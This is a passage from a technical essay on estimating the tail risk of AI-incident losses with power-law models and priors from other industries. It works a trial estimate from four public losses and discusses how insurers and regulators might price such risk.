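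The nuclear tail exponent of about 0.7 comes from *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2018), which used a database of 99 incidents that killed someone or caused more than $50,000 in damage. If all 99 losses follow the power law, the usual standard error gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.56 to 0.84.

Extreme weather has a thinner tail. In *Predicting hazards of climate extremes*, Pacifici, Padoan and Mysiak (2025) fitted generalized Pareto distributions to the largest daily losses and death tolls from floods, storms and extreme temperatures in the European Union from 1980 to 2023. They reported the shape parameter ξ, which is 1/α.

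| Type of harm | Events in the tail | Threshold | Tail exponent α | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-incident costs | 99 | $50,000 | 0.7 | 0.56 to 0.84 |
| European weather losses | 118 | €1.34 billion | 2.5 | 1.5 to 5.9 |
| European weather deaths | 67 | 418 deaths | 2.0 | 1.1 to 5.9 |

The European intervals are wide because the generalized Pareto does not assume an exact power law. The 118 losses determine the exponent with about the same relative precision as ten losses would if an exact power law were assumed. A prior worth ten losses and centred on 2.5 reflects this precision, and would give an average exponent of 1.73 in the twenty-loss example. Counting all 99 nuclear incidents in full would give 0.77. The nuclear record therefore has far more influence, partly because its analysts made a stronger assumption about the shape of the tail.

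The evidence is less consistent for cyber losses. Dacorogna and colleagues concluded from the French complaints that the mean loss is finite, which for a power law requires an exponent above 1. They also describe two earlier studies that reached different conclusions about whether cyber losses resemble other operational losses. One used 30,000 cases from an insurance broker, and the other used 1,579 incidents from an operational-risk database.

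#### Which comparison fits AI?

Cyber losses have the most in common with AI incidents. Both involve software that many businesses share and can involve deliberate attacks. But the gendarmerie mainly serves rural areas and the outskirts of cities, so the complaints it receives come from individuals and businesses there. They may provide little evidence about a fault that hits thousands of large companies at once.

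Nuclear plants look less like chatbots, but Sornette and colleagues propose a mechanism that might carry over. An accident starts small and has a probability β of spreading to the next stage, where the additional damage is Λ times as large. If β and Λ are the same at every stage and Λ is above 1, the losses roughly follow a power law with exponent

α = ln(1/β)/ln Λ

With β = 1/2 and Λ = 3, α is 0.63. Reducing β to 1/4 doubles α to 1.26. AI agents that pass faulty work to one another could produce similar cascades, but an analyst would need estimates of β and Λ to calculate an exponent this way.

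In this model, preventing accidents from starting lowers their frequency and leaves the exponent unchanged. The nuclear record is consistent with that. After Chernobyl in 1986, the rate of incidents fell by about 70%, but Sornette and colleagues found no significant change in the shape of the tail. They also split the record into groups of about 25 incidents and found similar tails across the groups. A real change could go undetected in groups that small, since each exponent would have a standard error of about 0.14.

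The nuclear database shares a weakness with AI incident records because its compiler relied partly on press reports. If a loss ten times as large was twice as likely to be recorded, the true exponent would be 1.0 instead of 0.7. Shevchenko and Wüthrich point out that banking data have the opposite bias because they usually omit banks that collapsed.

Weather losses are better documented, but that is not a reason to give them more weight in an estimate for AI, because they have the weakest connection to it. A storm affects a limited area, nobody directs it at the most vulnerable target, and it does not copy itself.

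An analyst who doubts that another industry's losses resemble AI losses can discount them by counting each as a fraction of an AI loss. If each nuclear incident counts as a tenth of an AI loss, the average exponent in the twenty-loss example is 1.09. It is better to choose the industry and the discount before seeing the results, because someone who chooses them afterward can get almost any answer.

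### Letting the data set the weight

Hierarchical models estimate the discount from the data. Shevchenko and Wüthrich describe one for banks that each have too few losses to analyse alone. Each bank has its own parameter, drawn from a distribution that the banks share. The analyst chooses the shared distribution that makes the banks' combined records most probable, then uses it as the prior for each bank.

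For power-law losses with a shared gamma distribution, group j contributes the factor

Γ(a + n_j)/Γ(a) × b^a/(b + T_j)^(a + n_j)

and the analyst picks the a and b that maximise the product over all groups. If the groups have similar exponents, a comes out large and each group borrows heavily from the others. If they differ widely, a is small and each group relies mainly on its own losses.

A prior can be fitted to three exponents: 0.7 for nuclear incidents (from 99 incidents), 2.5 for European weather losses (counted as ten losses), and 1.4 for terrorism, which Clauset and Woodard estimated from 994 attacks. These exponents differ so much that together they provide very little information about a new industry. The best-fitting prior is centred on about 1.3 and carries only as much weight as about six losses. Adding it to the twenty-loss example lowers the average exponent from 1.5 to 1.46.

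Three groups are also too few to determine the prior's weight. They are compatible with a weight of anything from one loss to 30, and at 30 the average exponent would be 1.28. Adding more industries would help, but the model assumes that the analyst has no reason beforehand to expect a higher or lower exponent for AI than for the rest. This assumption is easier to accept for a group of similar banks than for a mixture of reactors, floods and bombings, especially when some losses are measured in money and others in deaths.

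The assumption is more reasonable for different kinds of AI incident. In the earlier example, separate fits to ten vehicle losses and ten chatbot losses gave exponents of 2 and 1.2. A shared prior centred on 1.5 and worth ten losses would move these to 1.71 and 1.33. The average of the two plug-in means would then be 3.2 times the threshold, compared with 4 for separate fits and 3 for pooled data. The weight of ten losses is an assumption, because two groups are too few to determine it.

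### Severity in tests of AI models

Researchers can use tests to produce thousands of AI errors instead of waiting for accidents. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) gave 10,000 factual questions to each of 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Other language models scored each error in half-point steps, from 0.5 for a slight imprecision to 4 for a confident fabrication. Wang then fitted five families of distributions to each model's scores. A stretched exponential fit best for 13 models, a truncated power law for four and an exponential for four. A pure power law was not the best fit for any model.

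This does not show that losses from AI errors have thin tails. The scale stops at 4, so an invented date and an invented court ruling that costs someone a fortune get the same score if both are confident fabrications. Wang accepts that a bounded scale with eight positive levels cannot support claims about the far tail.

Converting scores to losses also requires an assumption about how much harm each point represents. Wang uses a formula from earthquake research, in which the number of errors scoring at least m is proportional to 10^(−bm). (This b is the slope of the scores and is unrelated to the gamma prior.) Earthquake magnitudes are logarithmic, so an exponential distribution of magnitudes is a power law in energy. Similarly, if each extra point on Wang's scale meant ten times as much harm, b would be the tail exponent α. The fitted slopes run from about 0.6 to 1.25, so mean harm would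 be infinite for some models and finite for others. If each point meant 100 times as much harm, every exponent would be half as large. The study does not measure harm, so we cannot tell from it whether either conversion is right.

The slope also depends on the threshold. Among the 14 models that use all their parameters for every word, larger models tended to have heavier upper tails when an automatic rule chose the threshold (the correlation between size and slope was −0.56). The correlation was +0.79 when the threshold was fixed at the lowest positive score.

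Wang's test of extrapolation is more useful. It used errors on the two easiest levels of question to predict how many errors would score 3 or more on the two hardest. The predictions were too low for 17 of the 21 models and within a factor of 1.5 for the other four. The average slope was almost the same on easy questions (0.92) as on hard ones (0.96), but harder questions produced more errors at every severity.

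If AI losses behaved the same way, moving AI to harder work would make large losses more frequent without changing α much. An analyst's main mistake would then be reusing the old incident rate. The averages are similar, but the differences for individual models are larger, with a standard deviation of 0.22. A shift of that size would matter a great deal for an exponent near 1.

The scores are uncertain. In a manual check, about a third of the errors that the language models had scored at 2 deserved a lower score. Wang also left out reasoning models and proprietary systems, so the results may not apply to the most capable AI.

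### Scenarios for disasters that have not happened

Carpenter and colleagues argue that relying on past events alone is misleading, because some of the worst AI harms have not happened yet and no one has thought of them. They propose a process called dark speculation, in which one team writes a detailed account of a catastrophe and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates its probability and cost. The teams publish the results and then start on another scenario. The process is modeled on a US government exercise that asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across Atlanta.

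In their mathematics, an analyst who relies on history underestimates expected annual loss by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

where λ is the annual frequency of the imagined event, ξ is its average cost (not the tail parameter), and π is the chance that the analyst would have allowed for it anyway. The missing amount comes from events left out of the frequency. Carpenter and colleagues note that the analyst does not necessarily underestimate how severe an event would be once it happens. They also assume that the average loss is finite, so their framework cannot settle whether α is above 1.

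The formula calculates how far the historical estimate falls short of the underwriters' estimates of λ and ξ, which it takes as the standard, so it does not prove that speculation makes estimates more accurate. When the paper adds errors to the underwriters' cost estimates, it assumes that those errors average zero. Biased speculation can be worse than none, although the paper says it is better if it keeps producing new scenarios. If a scenario's real expected cost is $1 million a year, ignoring it causes an error of $1 million, but estimating it at $5 million causes an error of $4 million.

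Carpenter and colleagues consider that frightening stories could inflate estimates. They propose separating the people who write the scenarios from the underwriters, so that sceptical underwriters can assign a low probability to a dramatic scenario. They also warn that people tend to imagine disasters like the ones they already know. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system cause harm, has the same weakness, even if insurers use the results to set prices.

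In nuclear engineering, expert scenarios can be tested against real losses. Engineers list the ways an accident could start and spread, estimate the probability of each step, and combine them. Sornette and colleagues compared one such set of calculations from the 1970s with the 99 recorded incidents. The calculated frequency of losses above $1 billion was too low by a factor of about 100. The engineers had treated each reactor as a separate system and largely ignored cascades. Specialists already suspected that these calculations were too low for extreme events, and the database covers many kinds of nuclear facility. Still, the comparison shows that experts can badly underestimate disasters even when they know the technology well.

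Suppose there are five AI incidents a year above the $1 million threshold, and experts think there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of a loss above $10 billion in any year. In the twenty-loss example, that chance is 1 in 200,000 with the plug-in exponent and 1 in 7,300 with the predictive distribution. If all losses follow one power law, the experts' estimate implies an exponent of 0.92, while an estimate of 1 in 10,000 would imply 1.17. The mean is infinite when the exponent is 1 or less, so a tenfold disagreement about this one scenario, which would be unsurprising, can determine whether the mean is infinite.

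The analyst could instead treat the scenario as a separate source of loss, but then the power law should not also cover the same disasters. One way to avoid this overlap is to use the power law for the first $1 billion of any loss and the scenario for the rest. With five incidents a year, the power law contributes about $19 million to the expected annual loss after allowing for uncertainty about α. A $10 billion disaster with a 1-in-1,000 annual chance adds $9 million, for a total of about $28 million. If the experts' probability is ten times too low, the total should be about $109 million.

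## A trial estimate from public AI losses, and how to report it

Four well-known losses have published dollar amounts large enough to try the method on: a trading failure at the brokerage Knight Capital, Australia's Robodebt scheme, Zillow's home-buying business and a deepfake fraud at the engineering firm Arup. They are a convenience sample, neither drawn at random nor found by a systematic search, so they can test the method but not measure AI risk. They give a tail exponent of about 0.3, which is not believable.

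### The inclusion rule and the losses

An analyst should fix the rule for including losses before estimating anything. The rule here has three conditions. An automated system, or a person deceived by AI-generated material, must have made the decisions that caused the loss. The loss must exceed $10 million, the threshold x_m. The company, a regulator, a government or a major news outlet must have published the amount. Only direct losses count, which excludes fines and falls in share price, and the amounts are not adjusted for inflation.

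The threshold excludes most of the familiar AI mishaps. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) lists several with known costs. A chatbot's mistake about Air Canada's fares cost the airline $812, a US court imposed a $5,000 sanction over legal citations invented by a chatbot, and a software agent stuck in a loop used about $47,000 of computing.

Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, according to the SEC (2013), the US markets regulator. A faulty update had reactivated an old, defective function in the firm's automated order router, which sent more than 4 million orders into the market while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The rule excludes the $12 million penalty that followed.

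Robodebt used an unlawful automated calculation to demand repayment of welfare debts that people did not owe. Reuters (2025) reports that the government's total repayment and compensation costs were A$2.4 billion, or about $1.56 billion at the article's exchange rate. An official inquiry found that the scheme caused multiple suicides, which a dollar figure does not measure.

A narrower count gives a loss of A$1.34 billion, or about $870 million. According to The Conversation, the government agreed in 2020 to repay A$751 million and to pay A$112 million in interest, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. A court approved the 2025 amount only on 23 June 2026 (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*), about six and a half years after the scheme ended. An analyst working in 2021 would have entered a much smaller loss.

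Zillow wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million in one quarter because it had bought them for more than it now expected to sell them for (Zillow Group, 2021). It expected to lose a further $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter. The rule counts only the $304 million already booked.

An Arup employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues, then sent the fraudsters $25.6 million in 15 transfers (Fortune, 2024). The fraud became public in February 2024, but Arup confirmed only later that it was the victim, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*.

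| Loss | When | Amount | ln(x/x_m) | AI in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 2015–2019 | $1.56 billion | 5.05 | No, a fixed rule |
| Knight Capital | 2012 | $460 million | 3.83 | No, faulty conventional code |
| Zillow | 2021 | $304 million | 3.41 | Arguable |
| Arup | 2024 | $25.6 million | 0.94 | Yes |

The stricter definition requires a system that learned from data or generated content. Arup clearly meets it. Zillow is harder to judge, because the company blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices without mentioning an algorithm. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* links the write-offs to the forecasting problem but also reports that the business needed more capital than Zillow wanted to commit. The calculation below counts Zillow as meeting the definition despite this doubt.

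### The estimate

The four logarithms sum to 13.23, so the estimated exponent is 4/13.23 = 0.30. The sum is almost the same as in the twenty-loss example, but it comes from only four losses. The table repeats the calculation without the largest loss and under the stricter definition. The adjusted means use Jeffreys's prior, and the two caps are $50 billion and $1 trillion.

| | All four | Without Robodebt | Zillow and Arup only |
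|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated α | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Exact 95% interval | 0.08 to 0.66 | 0.08 to 0.88 | 0.06 to 1.28 |
| Chance that α is 1 or less | 99.9% | 98.8% | 93% |
| Plug-in mean, cap of $50 billion | $5.5 billion | $3.5 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Adjusted mean, cap of $50 billion | $8.5 billion | $7.3 billion | $6.9 billion |
| Plug-in mean, cap of $1 trillion | $44 billion | $23 billion | $9.3 billion |
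| Adjusted mean, cap of $1 trillion | $99 billion | $86 billion | $87 billion |

The smallest adjusted figure is almost 12 times the $587 million average of the four recorded losses. Heavy tails normally produce a gap between the fitted mean and the recorded average, but this gap comes almost entirely from losses that nobody has seen.

The adjusted mean depends far more on the choice of cap than on which of these losses the analyst includes. Raising the cap 20-fold, from $50 billion to $1 trillion, multiplies the adjusted mean by about 12. Discarding half the sample, including the two largest losses, lowers it by less than a fifth at the lower cap and by about a tenth at the higher one. With so few losses and such low exponents, the cap largely determines the adjusted mean, which is between 14% and 17% of the lower cap and between 9% and 10% of the higher one. The stability of the adjusted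 means across the columns is therefore not evidence that they are reliable.

The plug-in means depend more on the losses, but they also rise several-fold with the cap. Including uncertainty about α raises the estimate from all four losses by a factor of 1.6 at the lower cap and 2.2 at the higher one. For Zillow and Arup alone, the factors are 3.8 and 9.4.

Using the narrower count for Robodebt, or adding the further losses that Zillow expected, moves the estimate of α by less than 0.02. The estimate depends more on whether Zillow's loss counts as an AI loss. If it does not, Arup's is the only loss left. The formula then gives an α of 1.06, with an interval from 0.03 to 3.9, but a single loss cannot support an estimate.

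### Why the exponent is too low

With the exponent estimated at 0.30, the predictive distribution implies that about one in 12 losses above $10 million would exceed $1 trillion. An ordinary corporate fraud that passed $10 million would then have an 8% chance of becoming one of the worst economic disasters in history, which is hard to believe.

The interval of 0.08 to 0.66 accounts only for chance variation among losses drawn at random from one power law, but these four losses are famous largely because they were expensive. Suppose a loss ten times as large is ten times as likely to become well known enough to make such a list. The true exponent is then 1 higher than the estimate, or 1.30 instead of 0.30. The mean becomes finite, at about $43 million, and the plug-in chance of a loss above $1 trillion falls from 1 in 32 to 1 in 3.2 million. An analyst cannot tell from the four losses how strong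 this selection was.

A true power law has the same exponent above every threshold, but here the estimate rises from 0.30 at $10 million to 0.56 at $100 million and 1.44 at $300 million. This hints that the losses don't follow a single power law. But only three losses exceed $300 million, and the interval there runs from 0.30 to 3.5, so the rise could be chance.

#### A larger sample has the same problem

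Xu and colleagues also assembled 31 public events with dollar amounts to check that their model's losses are plausible in size. They describe 14 of these individually, and ten of the 14, not counting Knight Capital, are cyber or software losses above $10 million. The ten include Delta's disruption after a faulty software update ($500 million), the Equifax data breach ($575 million) and the cyberattack on the payments company Change Healthcare ($2.3 billion). None of the ten is an AI loss, but including them shows how a larger list of famous cases would change the estimate.

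| Threshold | Losses above it | Estimated α | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10 | 0.29 | 0.14 to 0.49 |
| $100 million | 9 | 0.66 | 0.30 to 1.16 |
| $250 million | 8 | 1.41 | 0.61 to 2.55 |

The exponent at $10 million is almost the same as for the four AI losses, but the interval is narrower, so collecting more cases in the same way has made the analyst more confident in a wrong answer. The intervals at the lowest and highest thresholds do not overlap. Nine of the ten losses lie between $190 million and $2.3 billion, whereas a power law starting at $10 million would put most losses near $10 million unless its exponent were very low.

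The list has other faults that an AI list could easily share. Two of the ten losses, at the shipping company Maersk and the delivery company FedEx, came from the same malware, NotPetya, so they are not independent. Delta's figure is the company's own and is disputed, and Change Healthcare's is a projection. Xu and colleagues use the amounts only to check the scale of losses and warn against using them to estimate frequencies.

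#### Adding small losses lowers the estimate of harm

The largest error in the four-loss record is probably that it omits smaller losses. Many frauds and failures costing between $10 million and $20 million may never become public or well known. Adding 16 losses of $15 million each would raise the estimated exponent to 1.01.

Those 16 losses would also raise the estimated frequency of incidents fivefold, but the expected harm would still fall. Four losses in about 14 years, from 2012 to 2026, give a rate of 0.29 a year. With the $50 billion cap, the plug-in estimate of annual harm is $1.6 billion. Adding the 16 losses lowers it to about $130 million, even though they add $240 million to the recorded total. Because the estimate falls by more than 90% when additional harm is discovered, it is a poor guide to the amount of harm.

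The previous section fitted an outside prior to nuclear, weather and terrorism losses, centred on an exponent of 1.3 and with the weight of about six losses. Combining it with the four AI losses raises the average exponent only to 0.56, because the logarithms of the AI losses are so large. Yet it lowers the adjusted mean from $8.5 billion to $1.7 billion with the $50 billion cap, and from $99 billion to $11 billion with the $1 trillion cap. Neither prior corrects for how the losses were selected.

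### What to report

Anyone who publishes an estimate like this should give readers enough to see which parts come from data and which from assumptions. At a minimum, that means:

- the inclusion rule and the full list of losses, with the date on which each amount was current and a note of any losses that share a cause;
- the threshold, the estimated exponent with its exact interval, and the same figures at one or two higher thresholds;
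- the prior, described as a number of losses and a central exponent, with results under at least one alternative;
- the exceedance curve, plug-in and adjusted;
- the capped mean at several caps, with a reason for each cap;
- the results without the largest event and under a stricter definition of AI;
- the incident rate, with its own interval and the period it covers.

The exceedance curve deserves the most prominent place because it does not depend on the cap until the loss size reaches it. For the four losses it looks like this:

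| Loss greater than | Plug-in, α = 0.30 | Predictive, Jeffreys's prior | Predictive, prior from other industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 50% | 53% | 30% |
| $1 billion | 25% | 30% | 10% |
| $50 billion | 8% | 14% | 2% |
| $1 trillion | 3% | 8% | 0.7% |

Even a reader who knows nothing about tail exponents can see from the last row that the estimate has failed. The expected loss of $8.5 billion would not have shown this, because it might seem alarming but possible.

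Reporting the mean under several caps shows how much of it comes from losses larger than any on record. If the mean barely changes between a cap of $1 billion and a cap of $1 trillion, readers can ignore the choice of cap. Here the mean rises almost in proportion to the cap, so it provides little information about the losses.

The definition of a loss also affects the cap. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the total cost of the attacks of 11 September 2001 at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, of which $56 billion was property damage and loss of life. Most of the rest was lost economic output. Including such indirect costs probably lowers α, because they probably grow faster than direct costs. A small fraud, for example, does not frighten consumers or shut down an industry. If indirect costs were the same proportion of direct costs in every disaster, including them would leave α unchanged.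 An analyst who counts only direct damage but uses world output as the cap should explain why.

The incident rate needs the same care as the exponent because yearly harm depends on both. If events arrive independently at a constant rate, four events in 14 years are consistent with rates from 0.08 to 0.73 a year, a ninefold range. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* avoids estimating an absolute rate from public data because its sources count different things. Its contributors would like an equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. To calculate that, an analyst would need a measure of AI use as well as a count of losses, and would have to use the same threshold for the rate as for the exponent.

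### How insurers handle the problem now

Insurers cannot wait for a good estimate of α. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a pricing formula that can start with little loss data:

premium = severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation / (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected loss. Exposure means how much the customer uses AI, ideally measured from records of the system's activity. The next two terms adjust for the system's design and safeguards and for the industry that uses it. The accumulation term is an extra charge in case one fault hits many customers at once.

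Severity is a single number, which the contributors suggest estimating from insurers' own incident data, the cost of similar incidents without AI, and red-teaming. They expect red-teaming to show how bad the worst failures could be. The comparison with non-AI incidents is sensible for routine claims, since a chatbot that copies protected text creates much the same legal exposure as an employee who copies it. The evidence is weaker for the far tail, because red-teaming can prove that a certain harm is possible, but a failed attack does not set a maximum.

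An error in severity multiplies every premium by the same factor, so the relative differences between customers stay the same. Nuclear insurers vary premiums by up to about 40% according to safety inspections, and cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for good security. Similar discounts could reward safer AI systems even if the overall level of premiums were wrong. An insurer with the wrong overall level could still go bankrupt, however, and the contributors say that the accumulation charge is the greatest source of uncertainty.

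#### Severities set by scenario

Xu and colleagues price a single task carried out by an AI agent, such as a change to a customer's database. They assume the cost of a failure follows a lognormal distribution, with a different average for each kind of work: $501,000 for financial tasks, $24,300 for coding, $13,400 for web and customer support, and $4,100 for documents. They chose these values using public incidents because no insurer has enough claims from AI agents. An expert review left 295 of 300 labels unchanged, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this supports the labelling rules, not the dollar amounts.

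The lognormal removes most of the far tail. For financial tasks, they anchor the upper end to Knight Capital's loss, but their distribution puts the chance of a loss that large at only about 1 in 17 million per failure. That may be reasonable for one task with limited permissions, but it would be a poor guide to everything an automated trading system might do. This is partly why they restrict their method to agents with a defined role.

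Their premium includes an explicit charge for the tail:

premium = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × average of the worst 5% of outcomes

where θ covers a margin on ordinary losses and λ is the price of holding capital against bad ones. In one worked example, an agent updates a live database without a trial run. The expected loss is $6,453 and the worst 5% of outcomes average about $18,327. With θ = 0.05, λ = 0.3 and a $50 administrative charge, the premium is $12,324, almost twice the expected loss.

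In the simulations, premiums that left out the tail charge covered the insurer's claims and costs in fewer than 5% of runs. Adding the charge raised this to 24% at λ = 0.3 and 80% at λ = 1, but fewer customers bought insurance. The simulated insurer had no outside capital or reinsurance, so a real insurer would cover its claims and costs more often than in these runs.

#### The $50 billion line

Insurers already call a loss of a few hundred million dollars catastrophic. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that losses in the low tens of billions would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity. As a rule of thumb, it treats scenarios above about $50 billion as societal-scale and almost uninsurable by private markets.

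Beyond that line they look to other arrangements, including mutual insurance among AI developers, bonds that pay out after a catastrophe, and government support. They base these on the US system for nuclear accidents, in which insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the industry covers about the next $13 billion, and the government comes after that.

Uncertainty about α affects how much of the expected loss falls on each side of such a line. In the twenty-loss example with a cap of $1 trillion, losses above $50 billion contribute 0.2% of the expected loss under the plug-in exponent and 23% under the predictive distribution. A government that used the plug-in figure would conclude that promising to cover the excess added almost nothing to its expected costs. For the four AI losses the share is 91%, but that figure is subject to all the faults of the sample.

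Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public statements about their coverage. Their six conditions for a risk to be insurable include a limited maximum loss, independent losses, and a probability and severity that can be assessed. A policy limit caps the insurer's loss from one customer, but it doesn't make losses independent across customers. They identify the failure of an AI model that many companies use as the one genuinely new problem for insurers. They cite a warning from Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon that insurers might absorb a very large loss at one company but cannot readily price an AI provider's mistake that affects many customers at once.

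### Premiums, capital and regulation need different figures

An expected value combines how often losses happen with how large they are, but the people who use it usually need to know the two separately. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) separates them for software subscriptions with usage limits, including AI services. Premiums must cover the expected loss plus a margin, and reserves must be large enough to keep the chance of running out below a chosen level.

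In the twenty-loss example with a cap of $1 billion, including uncertainty about α raises the expected loss per incident by 28% and the average of the worst 5% of outcomes by about 72%, from $21 million to $36 million. Under Xu and colleagues' formula, with θ = 0.05 and λ = 0.3, the premium per incident therefore rises by about 58%, from $9.3 million to $14.7 million, so an insurer who increased the old premium by only 28% would charge too little.

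Regulators commonly require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a loss expected once in 200 years, so capital depends on a high percentile of losses rather than the mean. With five incidents a year, there is about a 1-in-200 chance that the year's largest loss exceeds the level that one incident in 1,000 exceeds. In the twenty-loss example, that level is $100 million with the plug-in exponent and $245 million with the predictive distribution. Raising the cap from $1 billion to $1 trillion changes neither figure, although it raises the adjusted mean by about two thirds.

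The 1-in-200 standard can also leave out a very large loss if its annual chance is below 0.5%. Xu and colleagues consider a provider with a million customers and a 1% annual chance of a shared failure costing each customer $50,000. The expected annual loss is $500 million, but in any year the failure would cost either nothing or $50 billion. The standard would require enough capital for the whole $50 billion at a 1% chance, but none at 0.4%. Gomes suggests using the average of the worst 0.5% of years when losses beyond the cut-off are important, which would be $40 billion in the 0.4% case. But whenever the mean is finite only with a cap on losses, the same is true of this average, which brings back the original difficulty.

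The choice of cap can reverse a regulator's ranking of two policies. Suppose one policy would halve the number of incidents and another would limit every loss to $1 billion. Under the adjusted means from the twenty-loss example, if the largest possible loss is $1 trillion, halving the number of incidents saves $3.1 million per original incident and limiting losses saves $2.5 million. If the largest possible loss is a year of world output, the savings are $6.5 million and $9.2 million, so limiting losses is better. The chance that an incident exceeds the $1 billion line in California's SB 53 is 1 in 4,200 under either cap.
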